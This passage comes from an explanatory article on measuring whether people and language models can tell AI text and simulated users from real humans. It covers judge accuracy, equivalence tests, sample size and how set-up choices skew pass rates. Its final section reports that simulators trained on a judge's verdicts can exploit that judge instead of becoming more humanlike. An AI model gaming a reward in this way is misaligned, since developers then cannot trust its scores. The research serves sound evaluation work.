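| Judge | AI answers by | Alignment when picking the AI | Alignment when picking the human |
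|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With GPT-5's answers, people still gave considerable weight to length, even though it no longer distinguished AI answers from human ones, and made little use of punctuation and typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying habits learned from older models. Results from frequent chatbot users give this idea some support. When asked to pick the AI, these users did not rely on length in this way and were more accurate than other people, but they were no more accurate when asked to pick the human.

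The text had also changed. The regression's errors rose from 1.7% to 7.5% of pairs, so the sources were harder to separate. But GPT-5 still separated them much better than people did, so more humanlike text doesn't fully explain people's lower scores. The lower scores therefore have two causes, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The comparison between people and GPT-5 has one weakness. Each person gave a single verdict, so the human weights describe a crowd, whereas GPT-5's weights describe one model that judged 1,920 times. Punctuation may have had little weight for the crowd because most people ignored it, or because many people used it but disagreed about what it meant. Researchers would need many verdicts from each person to find out which.

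To measure meta-readout, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o record which features the judges mentioned in their written explanations and what they took each one to mean. They compared these reports with the weights that predicted the judges' choices. With GPT-4's answers, people's reports had an alignment of about 0.63 with their choices, while GPT-4's alignment was 0.10 when picking the AI and 0.18 when picking the human. GPT-5's alignment was 0.30 on both questions. GPT-5 wrote that detailed, readable and analytical answers seemed AI-written, but it tended to judge answers with those qualities to be human.

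Experimenters can learn only so much by asking judges for their reasons. GPT-5 was the best judge in the experiment, but someone who tried to learn its method from its explanations would have got some of the features backwards.

### More tests with people and machines on the same material

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* compares human and machine judges across a wider range of tasks. Its researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, who saw one item at a time. Half of the items came from humans.

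An earlier version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, based on 25,650 tests, compares people with support vector machines, simple trained classifiers that fit a boundary between two groups of points. For the language tasks, each point is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or sentence.

| Task | People's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing image captions | 57% | 78% |
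| Associating one word with another | 53% | much higher than people's |
| Holding a conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Naming objects in an image | 58% | 81% |
| Looking at an image (eye movements) | 57% | 80% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 58% | lower than people's |

In the conversation task, the classifier was more accurate than people, even though it saw only single sentences and they saw whole conversations. Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, was the hardest chatbot for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. When Blenderbot talked to another AI, people judged it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the participants in conversations between two people.

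The researchers also compared simple properties of the texts, such as sentence length, punctuation and parts of speech, and found no clear and systematic difference between people and AI. Yet classifiers using the embeddings could tell the texts apart well. In Zhao and colleagues' material, by contrast, punctuation and typos were very informative. Finding no differences in a chosen list of features is therefore weak evidence that the texts don't differ.

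Classifiers can also miss differences between human and AI answers. People beat the classifier on the colour task, so its poor result did not mean that the answers were the same. A classifier's performance can also depend on having been trained on the particular AI's output. When the researchers tested classifiers on AI systems absent from the training data, the classifiers still beat people on captions and word associations but did slightly worse than people on conversations. The researchers add that the comparison favours the classifiers, because they were trained for the task and the people were not.

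The same version describes a live test in which a judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo for up to 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time, though differences in the speed and length of replies, or answers in which the model called itself an AI, may have helped them. Even so, the contrast with the 57% for finished conversations matters for the first explanation. Transcripts from people and an AI might contain no detectable difference because nobody asked a revealing question, even if the people and the AI themselves would be easy to tell apart.

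Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, compared people with automated detectors on texts in 10 genres. Their 214 participants judged 500 texts, half written by humans and half by AI, and were right in about 59% of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks. Two detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts. People found factual, highly structured genres easier to judge than complex ones. They improved by only 0.1–0.2% with practice.

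Kalashnikova and colleagues found that the linguistic features they measured had no robust effect on people's verdicts. With the Strange Stories, by contrast, length and other features predicted people's choices. Participants tended to describe texts they judged AI-written as monotonous or poorly connected, but choosing such descriptions had very little effect on accuracy. They may have been reacting to general impressions that did not match anything the researchers measured.

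People can exceed 59% accuracy. The 19 specialists in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* averaged 87.6% across 16 collections of text in nine languages, about the same as the detectors in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, although on different texts. The participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* improved when they received feedback on each answer, so the texts must have contained differences that people could learn to recognize.

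A company whose simulated customers talk only to untrained staff may not mind that a classifier or a specialist could identify the simulations. But it can claim only that its current staff cannot tell simulated customers from real ones, and this may change as the staff gain experience with the simulator.

### When there are too few verdicts

All of these studies collected thousands of judgments, but studies of user simulators usually collect far fewer. Annotators in *SWE-Together* picked the simulated user as the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval: 40.5% to 51.6%). Since the interval includes 50%, *SWE-Together* correctly concludes that the annotators had no statistically reliable ability to tell simulated users from real ones. But it doesn't follow that the two are "generally indistinguishable" to human evaluators, as the paper also concludes, because the interval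 includes 42%, in which case annotators would pick out the real user 58% of the time.

People often misread a non-significant result as evidence of no difference, a mistake that *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A non-significant result means that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. Any difference may be negligible, or the study may have been too small or its data too variable to detect a meaningful one. An equivalence test distinguishes between these cases.

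The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Suppose a developer would accept a simulator whose true pass rate is within five points of 50%. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then tries to reject two claims:

- The true pass rate is 45% or lower.
- The true pass rate is 55% or higher.

The developer can conclude that the pass rate is close enough to 50% if they can reject, at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that it is 45% or lower and the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. Equivalently, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

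For *SWE-Together*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{312}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The 90% interval is therefore about 41.4% to 50.6%. The data reject a pass rate of 55% or higher, but they are fully compatible with one below 45%. They do not show equivalence within five points.

A study of this size had little chance of succeeding. Even if the simulated users had been indistinguishable from real people, the test would have succeeded only if annotators had picked them between 155 and 157 times out of 312, which would happen about 13% of the time.

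The formula in *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, gives the number of judgments needed:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})^2}{(\delta - |p - 0.5|)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the true pass rate and $\delta$ is the margin. The two z-scores, 1.645 and 1.282, correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and a 20% risk of missing it (in other words, 80% power). If the true rate is exactly 50% and the margin is five points, the result is

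$$n = 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 857$$

The number of judgments needed rises quickly if the simulator is slightly imperfect. With a true pass rate of 48%, which is still within the margin, the same formula gives about 2,400.

A small study can also miss a difference that a larger one would find. Zhao and colleagues collected 960 verdicts from people who had to pick the human over GPT-5, and roughly 55% were correct. With 312 verdicts, they would have had about an even chance of finding no significant difference, and they might have reported that people could not tell, even though GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time on the same pairs.

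### Verdicts that are not independent

These calculations treat every judgment as independent. In *SWE-Together*, four annotators made all 312 judgments, an average of 78 each. The 156 pairs came from only 52 coding tasks, each of which appeared three times with different coding assistants. If one annotator was good at spotting simulated users, or one task made the simulator easy to spot, this would affect many judgments at once.

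A standard correction for judgments that come in groups divides the sample size by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of judgments in each group and $\rho$ measures how strongly the judgments in a group resemble each other. With 78 judgments per annotator, even a $\rho$ of 0.02 would give a divisor of 2.54. The 312 judgments would then be worth about 123 independent ones, and the 95% interval would widen to roughly 37% to 55%. This value of $\rho$ is only an illustration, but large differences between annotators are plausible. The five experts in Russell and colleagues' study differed greatly in how many of the harder AI articles they caught.

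The remedy is to recruit more annotators and have each judge fewer pairs, as Zhao and colleagues did with one verdict per person. Their verdicts were still grouped, because 16 people judged each pair, so they calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing pairs at random and including all the verdicts on each pair drawn. A researcher could draw annotators at random in the same way, but this works poorly with only four annotators.

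### Choosing and reporting a margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. Some fields have conventions, such as drug regulators treating a new version of a medicine as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between the two versions falls between 0.80 and 1.25. For a user simulator, the margin should depend on its use. A team that wants to give trainees a believable customer can tolerate a larger gap than one that wants to estimate how real customers will behave.

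Another approach is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this so that readers don't have to accept a margin the researchers picked. For a pass rate, the calculation is

$$\delta_{\min} = |\hat{p} - 50\%| + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed pass rate and SE is its standard error. *SWE-Together*'s result gives $4 + 4.6 = 8.6$ points. If the judgments were independent, the paper could therefore claim that its simulated users' pass rate lies within about nine points of 50%. That is a useful finding, but a weaker one than "generally indistinguishable".

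Equivalence tests are also useful when a sample is very large. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for a negligible difference to be statistically significant. If a simulator passed in 49.5% of 100,000 judgments, an ordinary test would show a significant difference from 50%, but an equivalence test would show that the difference was less than one point.

An equivalence test measures only what its judges can detect, however large the sample. A thousand independent judgments with a pass rate of 50% would be good evidence that people like these annotators cannot pick out the simulated users of *SWE-Together*, but would not show that the simulated and real sessions are alike.

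### A language model judges the same simulator

*SWE-WhatIf* tests the *SWE-Together* simulator with a language model, GPT-6 Luna, as the judge. Luna received two versions of the same interaction, one with the real user and one with a simulated user, and had to classify which was real. The table lists each simulator's Turing distance (how far Luna's accuracy was from 50%), starting with the simulator that was easiest to distinguish from real users over whole sessions.

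| Simulator | Whole sessions | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Together* | 47.8 | 26.3 |
| Goal-prompted simulator | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| SWE-Interact | 28.7 | 26.0 |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 24.7 | 19.7 |

Luna picked the real user in either 97.8% or 2.2% of comparisons between whole *SWE-Together* sessions, so it could distinguish real sessions from the others almost every time. When it compared single replies, it picked the real user in either about 76% or about 24% of cases.

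The jump between single replies and whole sessions probably comes from how the simulator works. It has a script based on the real user's messages and decides when to send each one. *SWE-WhatIf* reports that when the coding assistant did something the script did not cover, the simulated user mostly accepted it or told the assistant to continue. In 96.1% of its replays, the simulated user let the assistant carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. A user who never objects may stand out over a whole session, even though one passive reply looks normal.

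*SWE-WhatIf* used different transcripts from the ones the four annotators judged. It ran the simulator with a different language model and on a different set of 89 tasks, 24 of which had not been in *SWE-Together*. It used only sessions in which the real user had objected to something the assistant did, and for the test of whole sessions, it told the assistant to repeat the actions that had drawn objections. A simulator that rarely objects would be unusually easy to spot under these conditions.

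Luna's result therefore doesn't prove that the annotators overlooked something, but it makes it risky to treat their 46% as a sign that the simulated users behave like real ones. Giving Luna the 156 pairs that the annotators saw would be a much better test. If Luna could tell the real sessions from the simulated ones in those pairs too, the sessions must differ, and the annotators must have scored near chance because they missed the differences or made too few judgments. If Luna couldn't, the simulator's developers would have better evidence of realism than they have now.

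## How the set-up changes the score

The two tests of the *SWE-Together* simulator differed in more than their judges, so the judges may not explain the whole gap between the results. More generally, any pass rate depends on the AI's outputs and on the experimenter's decisions about who judges, what instructions the judges get, how to prompt the AI and which human texts to compare with its outputs.

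### Tired and practised judges

Judging one transcript after another takes sustained attention, and people tend to get worse at such tasks over time, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* defines it as a falling probability of detecting rare but significant events and links it to mental fatigue.

A judge who is too tired to look for clues has to guess, which moves accuracy towards 50%. If a share $g$ of the verdicts are guesses and the judge is otherwise right with probability $a$, the accuracy is

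$$(1-g)\,a + 0.5\,g$$

A judge who is right 70% of the time when alert, but guesses on a fifth of the items, will score 66%, and the AI will look slightly more human than it should. When judges are usually wrong, guessing makes the AI look less human than it should. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games with the persona prompt. If a fifth of those verdicts had been guesses, the alert interrogators would have chosen it about 79% of the time.

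There is little direct evidence of fatigue in these tests. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that accuracy rose over the first 15–20 news texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". But three quarters of the participants judged 22 texts or fewer, so the decline comes from an unusually persistent minority. The paper's totals also conflict. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000. "Fake" was also an answer to a separate question about whether the news was legitimate, not whether AI wrote it. About 98% of the texts were AI-written, so a tired participant who called everything machine-made would have become more accurate.

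Other studies found no decline, though they were not well suited to detecting one. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) had 251 people compare pairs of opinion pieces and found no change between early, middle and late pairs, but the average judge saw only eight pairs. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, displaced readers judged 50 transcripts each. Their accuracy did not improve over the session, and the study reports no decline either.

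Participants judge AI text to be human less often as they learn during a session, but this learning seems to require feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, participants who received feedback averaged 65.1% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the others. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% per pair, or about 2.7-fold over a session of 20 pairs. Without it, accuracy did not reliably change during the session. Two studies of the same texts could therefore report accuracies ten points apart because only one gave feedback. A test without feedback is the better guide to how people judge now. Adding feedback shows what they could soon learn.

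Short sessions reduce judges' fatigue. Showing each judge the items in a different random order spreads the effect of any remaining fatigue evenly across the witnesses, so that no system benefits from always coming last. Researchers can also report accuracy separately for early and late items.

### Judges who do not try

Some judges never pay attention. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated Reddit discussions with an online survey. It used 240 pairs, each with a real discussion and a simulated one that replied to the same post. Each rater read eight pairs and judged which discussion in each was real, answering "Thread A", "Thread B" or "Cannot distinguish".

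| Stage of screening | Raters left |
|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 542 |
| After removing likely bots, repeat entries and people who gave one answer to all eight pairs | 515 |
| After removing people who finished in under two minutes | 436 |

The time limit alone removed 15% of the raters who had passed the other checks, because they had spent less than 15 seconds on each pair. Their guesses would have made every simulator look better. The limit was still lenient. Yu and colleagues give an example of a real discussion with 31 comments, whose median length is 14 words. Reading it at a normal speed takes nearly two minutes, and every pair contains two discussions. A rater who skimmed all eight pairs in five minutes would still have been counted.

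Another rule may have had the opposite effect. The instructions told raters that "Cannot distinguish" was a valid answer, but anyone who honestly gave it eight times was excluded. Excluding these raters makes the simulators look easier to spot than they are.

Including a deliberately weak system helps show how carefully judges read. OASIS, an older simulator in the comparison, matched real discussions on at most 2 of 12 statistical measures in any subject area. In one example, all 14 of its comments mentioned a desk and three opened with the same sentence. Yet the raters as a group failed to pick out the real discussion in 61.1% of the OASIS pairs. They failed more often, in 78.7% of pairs, with ThreadPDG, Yu and colleagues' simulator, but the OASIS result suggests that many raters were skimming or that the scoring was generous. Rathi and colleagues used the chatbot ELIZA for the same purpose.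 Their readers identified it as a machine 88% of the time, so inattention cannot explain why they mistook other witnesses for people.

Researchers can also test attention directly. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* asked participants what the texts had been about after three of the pairs, and excluded from the analysis 33 of the 291 participants for a wrong answer. Researchers can also pay for accuracy. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) describes an experiment that offered half of the people judging dating profiles a bonus for getting at least 75% right, which allows a direct comparison between judges with and without this incentive.

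Any exclusion rule gives researchers some freedom to choose the result they prefer. They can avoid suspicion of doing so by setting the rules before they see the data and reporting the score with and without the excluded judges.

### Counting "cannot tell" answers

Studies that let judges say they don't know differ in how they count that answer. Yu and colleagues grouped it with wrong choices. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* left it out of its sensitivity scores. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, which had people judge one profile at a time, counted "not sure" as a sign of suspicion, along with "likely" and "definitely" AI-generated.

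Suppose 100 people compare a real discussion with a simulated one. Of these, 45 choose the real one, 30 choose the simulated one and 25 cannot tell.

| Treatment of the 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 45% |
| Leave them out | 60% |
| Count half of them as right | 57.5% |

People who chose a side were right 1.5 times as often as they were wrong, although the first row makes it look as if people cannot identify the real discussion.

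Yu and colleagues then took a majority vote on each pair, which magnifies small differences in individual choices. A typical pair had 15 raters. If each had a 40% chance of choosing the real discussion, and all pairs were equally hard, the real discussion would fail to win a majority in 79% of pairs, about the same as ThreadPDG's score. With a 46% chance, it would fail in about 62% of pairs, close to the figure for OASIS. A difference of about six percentage points in individual choices could therefore produce the large gap between the two simulators. Raters who picked one of the three answers at random would give any simulator a score of about 91%. Reporting how many people gave each answer would avoid these problems.

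### What judges expect to find

Judges who see items one at a time have to estimate how many are AI-made, and a wrong estimate biases their answers. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar problem in identity checks, where screeners are more likely to miss a person using someone else's ID when such cases are rare. One suspected reason is that screeners become more willing to accept people in general. A judge who thinks AI texts are rare should likewise label more of them human, while one who expects many will label more texts of both kinds AI-made.

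In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos, one of them a deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than a control group who saw only real videos. Other viewers were warned that at least one video was fake. Only 21.6% correctly identified the deepfake as the only fake, and nearly half flagged more than one video, so the warning probably made them suspicious of real videos too. Expecting fakes may also help people look in the right places. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment in which priming people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their classifications.

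Experimenters can tell judges what proportion of the items are human, and should report how often human items are judged human, so that readers can see whether judges were suspicious of everything. Showing items in pairs removes the need to guess the proportion, because judges know that exactly one item in each pair is human. But judges will pick one even when that isn't true. Tabach asked judges which of two pieces a human had written, although both writers had used the same chatbot and mostly pasted in its text. The judges chose the writer who had been warned about AI detection 54% of the time. That differs from chance if the 1,999 verdicts are independent, but only 21 people wrote the texts, so a few unusual pieces could explain it.

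### The witness prompt

Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o several different prompts and showed the resulting conversations to the same group of displaced readers.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Persuade the interrogator that you are human | 30% |
| Sardonic | Be sarcastic and moody | 64% |
| TikTok | Write informally, with spelling and grammar mistakes | 84% |

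Real people were judged human 73% of the time, and the same model scored either far below that or above it, depending on its instructions. The 54-point range is about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and Llama when Jones and Bergen gave both the same persona. GPT-4o was even easier to fool as a judge and took the TikTok version for a person 95% of the time.

The prompt also affects scores for judges. Hager and colleagues compared accuracy on witnesses with and without the persona of an introverted student:

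| Judge | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Live human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero was about as accurate whether or not the witness had a persona, but it beat Opus 4.6 only when the witness had one. The judges' leaderboard ranking therefore depends partly on how many of the benchmark's witnesses have personas.

A pass rate describes a model together with its prompt. A poor result with a plain prompt doesn't show that the model would fail with a better one, and the best result from many prompts is partly luck. Rathi and colleagues guarded against luck by using the TikTok prompt, which had done best in an earlier study, and predicting its success before they collected the data.

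Choosing among outputs has a similar effect. ThreadPDG writes up to three drafts of a discussion and combines their best branches. Using GPT-5.4-mini, it matched real discussions on 33–58% of the statistical measures with one draft, depending on the subject area, and on 67–92% with three. The three-draft result would overstate performance for a developer who plans to use single drafts.

### The judge's instructions

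The wording of the question can matter a lot. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 did better than chance when it had to pick the AI and worse when it had to pick the human. The answer format matters too. When GPTZero labelled each witness in the benchmark separately, it was right 77.4% of the time. When Hager and colleagues compared its scores for the two witnesses in a pair and chose the more human one, accuracy rose to 89.4%. The format alone would account for most of this gain, since by the usual conversion an unbiased judge with 77.4% accuracy on single items should reach about 86% on pairs.

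The score also depends on which text the judge reads. GPTZero's accuracy on pairs fell from 89.4% to 86.2% when it received the interrogator's messages as well as the witness's. The interrogator is always human, so those messages add human text to both sides of each pair.

Earlier questions can suggest to participants what to look for. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, participants said which text was easier to read before they said which was human. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times as high when they had found the human text easier, which suggests that they often took the more readable text for the human one. They might have done so anyway, but the first question drew their attention to readability. An experimenter can keep that question from influencing the verdict by asking for the verdict first.

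Position is a particular problem with LLM judges. If the human item comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first item will score 50%, and the AI will seem to have passed perfectly. *SimulatorArena* tries to prevent this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and using its confidence to break ties. Suppose the judge picks the first conversation both times, with 90% confidence when it has the real user and 60% when it has the simulated one. The real user wins, so the judge is credited with telling them apart. This works only if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right, so a report should include how often the tie-break decided the result.

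People would remember a pair if they saw it again with the positions swapped, so experimenters balance the positions across pairs instead. Yu and colleagues put the real discussion on the left in 123 of their 240 pairs. The balance was less even for OASIS, at 44 of 80, so a rater who always chose the left would be right 55% of the time.

### Which human items the AI faces

When judges compare outputs in pairs, the AI's score depends on what its output is paired with. *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025) tested 255 engineering students on pairs of images of cars or buildings. One image in each pair was real and the other came from the image generator Midjourney, and the students had five seconds to pick the AI image. Some images showed ordinary designs and others futuristic ones.

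| | Real image ordinary | Real image futuristic |
|---|---|---|
| AI image ordinary | 75.8% | 55.4% |
| AI image futuristic | 91.3% | 70.6% |

Replacing an ordinary real image with a futuristic one lowered accuracy by about 20 points for both kinds of AI image. The students tended to take a futuristic design as a sign of AI, so a futuristic real building could make an ordinary AI image look genuine. The overall accuracy of 73.3% therefore depends on the mix of pairs that de Winter and colleagues chose, and a different mix could have produced anything from near chance to above 90%.

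Participants are less able to use topic or length to identify AI text when the human and AI texts are matched. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, GPT-4o continued the first 500 words of a human text, and participants compared its continuation with the author's own. The researchers trimmed both continuations to about 100 words.

Length affects different judges differently. In the 2025 study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was less accurate on longer transcripts. Hager and colleagues found no simple trend. Across conversations of different lengths, GPTZero's accuracy stayed between 79% and 100%, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 59% to 86%, though some of the length groups were small. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that people identified short human texts better than short AI ones, but their accuracy on human texts fell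 quickly as length increased. Participants may have assumed that long answers came from AI.

Developers can control message length through the witness prompt. In one version, *SimulatorArena* gives the simulator a length range based on the shortest and longest messages in the real conversation. This removes an obvious clue, but a simulator that needs this range may be too wordy when there is no real conversation to base it on.

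### Cleaning the texts

Researchers often edit items before judges see them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had people and an early version of ChatGPT play economic games and justify their decisions in writing. A further 647 people then tried to identify the AI's decisions, with a bonus for accuracy. Before the rating, the researchers:

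- removed justifications that revealed whether a human or an AI had written them
- removed human justifications of fewer than three words
- corrected typos and grammar mistakes in the remaining human ones

The last two steps changed only the human writing, and removed features that often distinguish people from AI. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for instance, typos were among the best clues. These steps therefore probably made the raters' task harder and made ChatGPT's writing look more human than it would have beside the originals.

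In the study by Dvorak and colleagues, raters did no better than chance in most games when they saw only the decisions. When they could also read the justifications, they beat chance in every game except one, in which players tried to choose the same planet. Cleaning the texts made differences harder to notice, so we can be confident that raters did notice them in the other games. But the result for the planet game is weak evidence that people could not have told the original texts apart.

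Yu and colleagues removed links and images from both discussions in each pair. Removing links from both can still help the AI, because 2.8% of real comments contained links and none of those by OASIS did. By contrast, standardising quotation marks, as in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, removes differences that may come only from how the researchers stored the texts. A sensible rule is to remove traces of the data collection and keep what people and the AI wrote. When the choice is unclear, researchers can test both versions.

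### Overlap between training and test material

Overlap between the test and what the judge has seen before can favour either side. A judge that has seen the test items, or others by the same writers, will do better than it would on new ones, which makes the AI look less human. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, each participant was a witness in up to four games. If a classifier is trained on some of a person's conversations and tested on the others, it can recognise that person's habits instead of learning how people in general differ from AI. Keeping all of a person's conversations in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

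An AI also gains an advantage if it has seen the human items it is compared with. For the statistical tests, Yu and colleagues divided their real discussions into three separate pools, one to generate from, one to set targets and one for the final comparison. ThreadPDG first has a language model read a real discussion and plan a new comment to match each real one, and a second model then writes the comments from the plan. But in the human test, raters saw the generated discussion next to the real discussion of the same post, which appears to be the one the first model had read. In one example, a real user replies to some technical terms with "Don't make me google those words, please", and the simulated user in the same place asks, "What jargon exactly?"

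ThreadPDG depends on real examples, so its 78.7% shows how well it can rework a discussion that already exists. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest developing simulators without it. ThreadPDG could do considerably worse on a new post with no replies yet.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a score:

- **Judges:** who they were, how many items each one judged, and whether they received feedback or a bonus
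- **Exclusions:** the rules, when the researchers set them, and the score with and without the excluded judges
- **Question:** the exact wording, the possible answers, and the treatment of "cannot tell"
- **Proportions:** the true share of AI items and what the judges were led to expect
- **Witness:** the model version, the full prompt, and how many prompts or drafts the researchers tried
- **AI judge:** the model version, the full prompt, and how often swapping the order changed the verdict
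- **Human items:** their source, and how the researchers matched them to the AI items
- **Editing:** every change to either side
- **Overlap:** anything that the AI or the judge had already seen of the test material
- **Results:** separate pass rates for people, the AI and a deliberately weak system, with the number of judgments behind each

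## What happens when systems are trained to pass

Most of the systems described so far were judged only after development was over. A developer can also use the judge in training, by rewarding the system whenever the judge takes its output for a person's. Pagan and colleagues did a mild version of this when they picked the most human-looking of 20 replies. Training on the judge's verdicts makes a pass harder to interpret, because a system can raise its score either by becoming more like people or by learning what fools that particular judge.

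### Why developers want realistic simulated users

Developers train and test assistants on large numbers of conversations, and collecting these from people is slow and expensive. The 909 conversations between people and AI assistants in *SimulatorArena* cost about $10,000 and took more than 20 minutes each on average. The paper reports that its simulated users cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

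The easiest way to make a simulated user is to tell an ordinary assistant model to play one, but developers train assistants to be helpful and explicit, and real users often aren't. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the example of a travel-planning chat that opens with "how are you". The real user says they are fine, while the assistant model playing the user immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

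Simulated users like that make the assistant's job too easy. *MIMESIS* reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real users on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When three leading models played the users, the same agent succeeded 82.4–84.4% of the time. A developer who tested the agent only with those simulated users would overestimate its success rate by about 20 percentage points.

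### How a verdict becomes a reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to imitate individual people in chats with AI assistants and in Reddit discussions. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely, and call their method Turing-RL. The simulator was Qwen3-8B, and the judge was a related model about 50 times its size. Training worked as follows:

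1. The researchers fine-tuned the simulator on real replies, each with a short explanation of why the user might have written it.
2. The simulator received a user's earlier messages, a summary of the user's habits and a new conversation, and wrote four possible replies.
3. The judge compared each reply with the one the user had really written, in random order, and gave a score from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). A score of 4 meant that it could not tell.
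4. A formula turned the score into a reward, with a deduction for replies much longer or shorter than the real one.
5. The training software compared each reward with the average of the four and made the above-average replies more likely.

For a score $s$, the reward before the deduction for length is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues set this cap because a simulator that seems much more human than real people is probably exploiting the judge, as they had seen in early experiments.

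Even with the cap, the model is rewarded for outdoing real people. Suppose the four replies score 3, 4, 5 and 7. Their rewards are 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, which average 0.54. The reply that scored 4, which the judge could not tell from the real one, gets a below-average reward, so training makes it less likely. A cap at 4 would have removed the incentive to go beyond a tie.

The judge follows long written rules. It gives each reply up to one point for each of three qualities:

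- **Target:** the reply responds to something in the conversation, from the user's point of view.
- **Goal:** this user would plausibly want to do what the reply does, such as joke, object or change the subject.
- **Style:** the wording, length, punctuation and roughness match the user's earlier messages.

It then sets four penalties, each between 0 and 1, for copying the user's old messages, confusing who is speaking, attacking a claim that nobody made, and writing like a chatbot. Signs of a chatbot include numbered plans, stock reassurance and too many dashes or semicolons. With $t$, $g$ and $y$ for the three qualities and $p_1$ to $p_4$ for the penalties, a reply's total is

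$$\max\!\left(0,\; t + g + y - \tfrac{3}{4}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4)\right)$$

The difference between the two totals determines the score. A gap of less than 0.25 in either direction counts as a tie, and a simulated reply that leads by 0.25 or more earns the maximum reward. The researchers probably added some very specific rules, such as a warning about stacked sarcastic questions, in response to replies a simulator had produced. Such rules can close only the loopholes the researchers have noticed.

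### Comparison with other rewards

Earlier methods reward a simulator for matching the one reply the user gave. Wang and colleagues tested two of them from the same starting point. In one, the similarity reward, a language model scores how much of the real reply's content the simulated reply contains. In the other, the likelihood reward, the simulator writes out its reasoning and gets a higher reward if that reasoning makes the real reply more probable under the model.

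Both are weak for the same reason: a person could reasonably say many things at any point in a conversation. Someone who has just received a recipe might ask about an ingredient, say thanks or change the subject. If the real user changed the subject, the similarity reward penalizes a natural question about the ingredient. The Turing reward can accept any reply this user might have written.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with a different judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rated Turing-RL's replies the most humanlike on both chat and Reddit, with a large lead on chat. The similarity reward did not significantly improve on fine-tuning alone. Turing-RL also matched the content of the real replies about as well as the simulator trained to do that. On customer-service dialogues of a kind absent from its training, Turing-RL scored 3.86, where 4 is a tie, compared with 3.65 for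 the similarity reward and 3.27 for fine-tuning alone.

Sonnet followed the same rules as the training judge, so a simulator that had learned to satisfy those rules without becoming more human could do well with both. Wang and colleagues therefore also recruited 360 people through Prolific. Each participant read earlier messages from ten users and, for each user, chose between the real reply and a simulated one. The table shows how often they chose the simulated reply. Each figure is based on 600 choices and has a margin of error of about five or six points.

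| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
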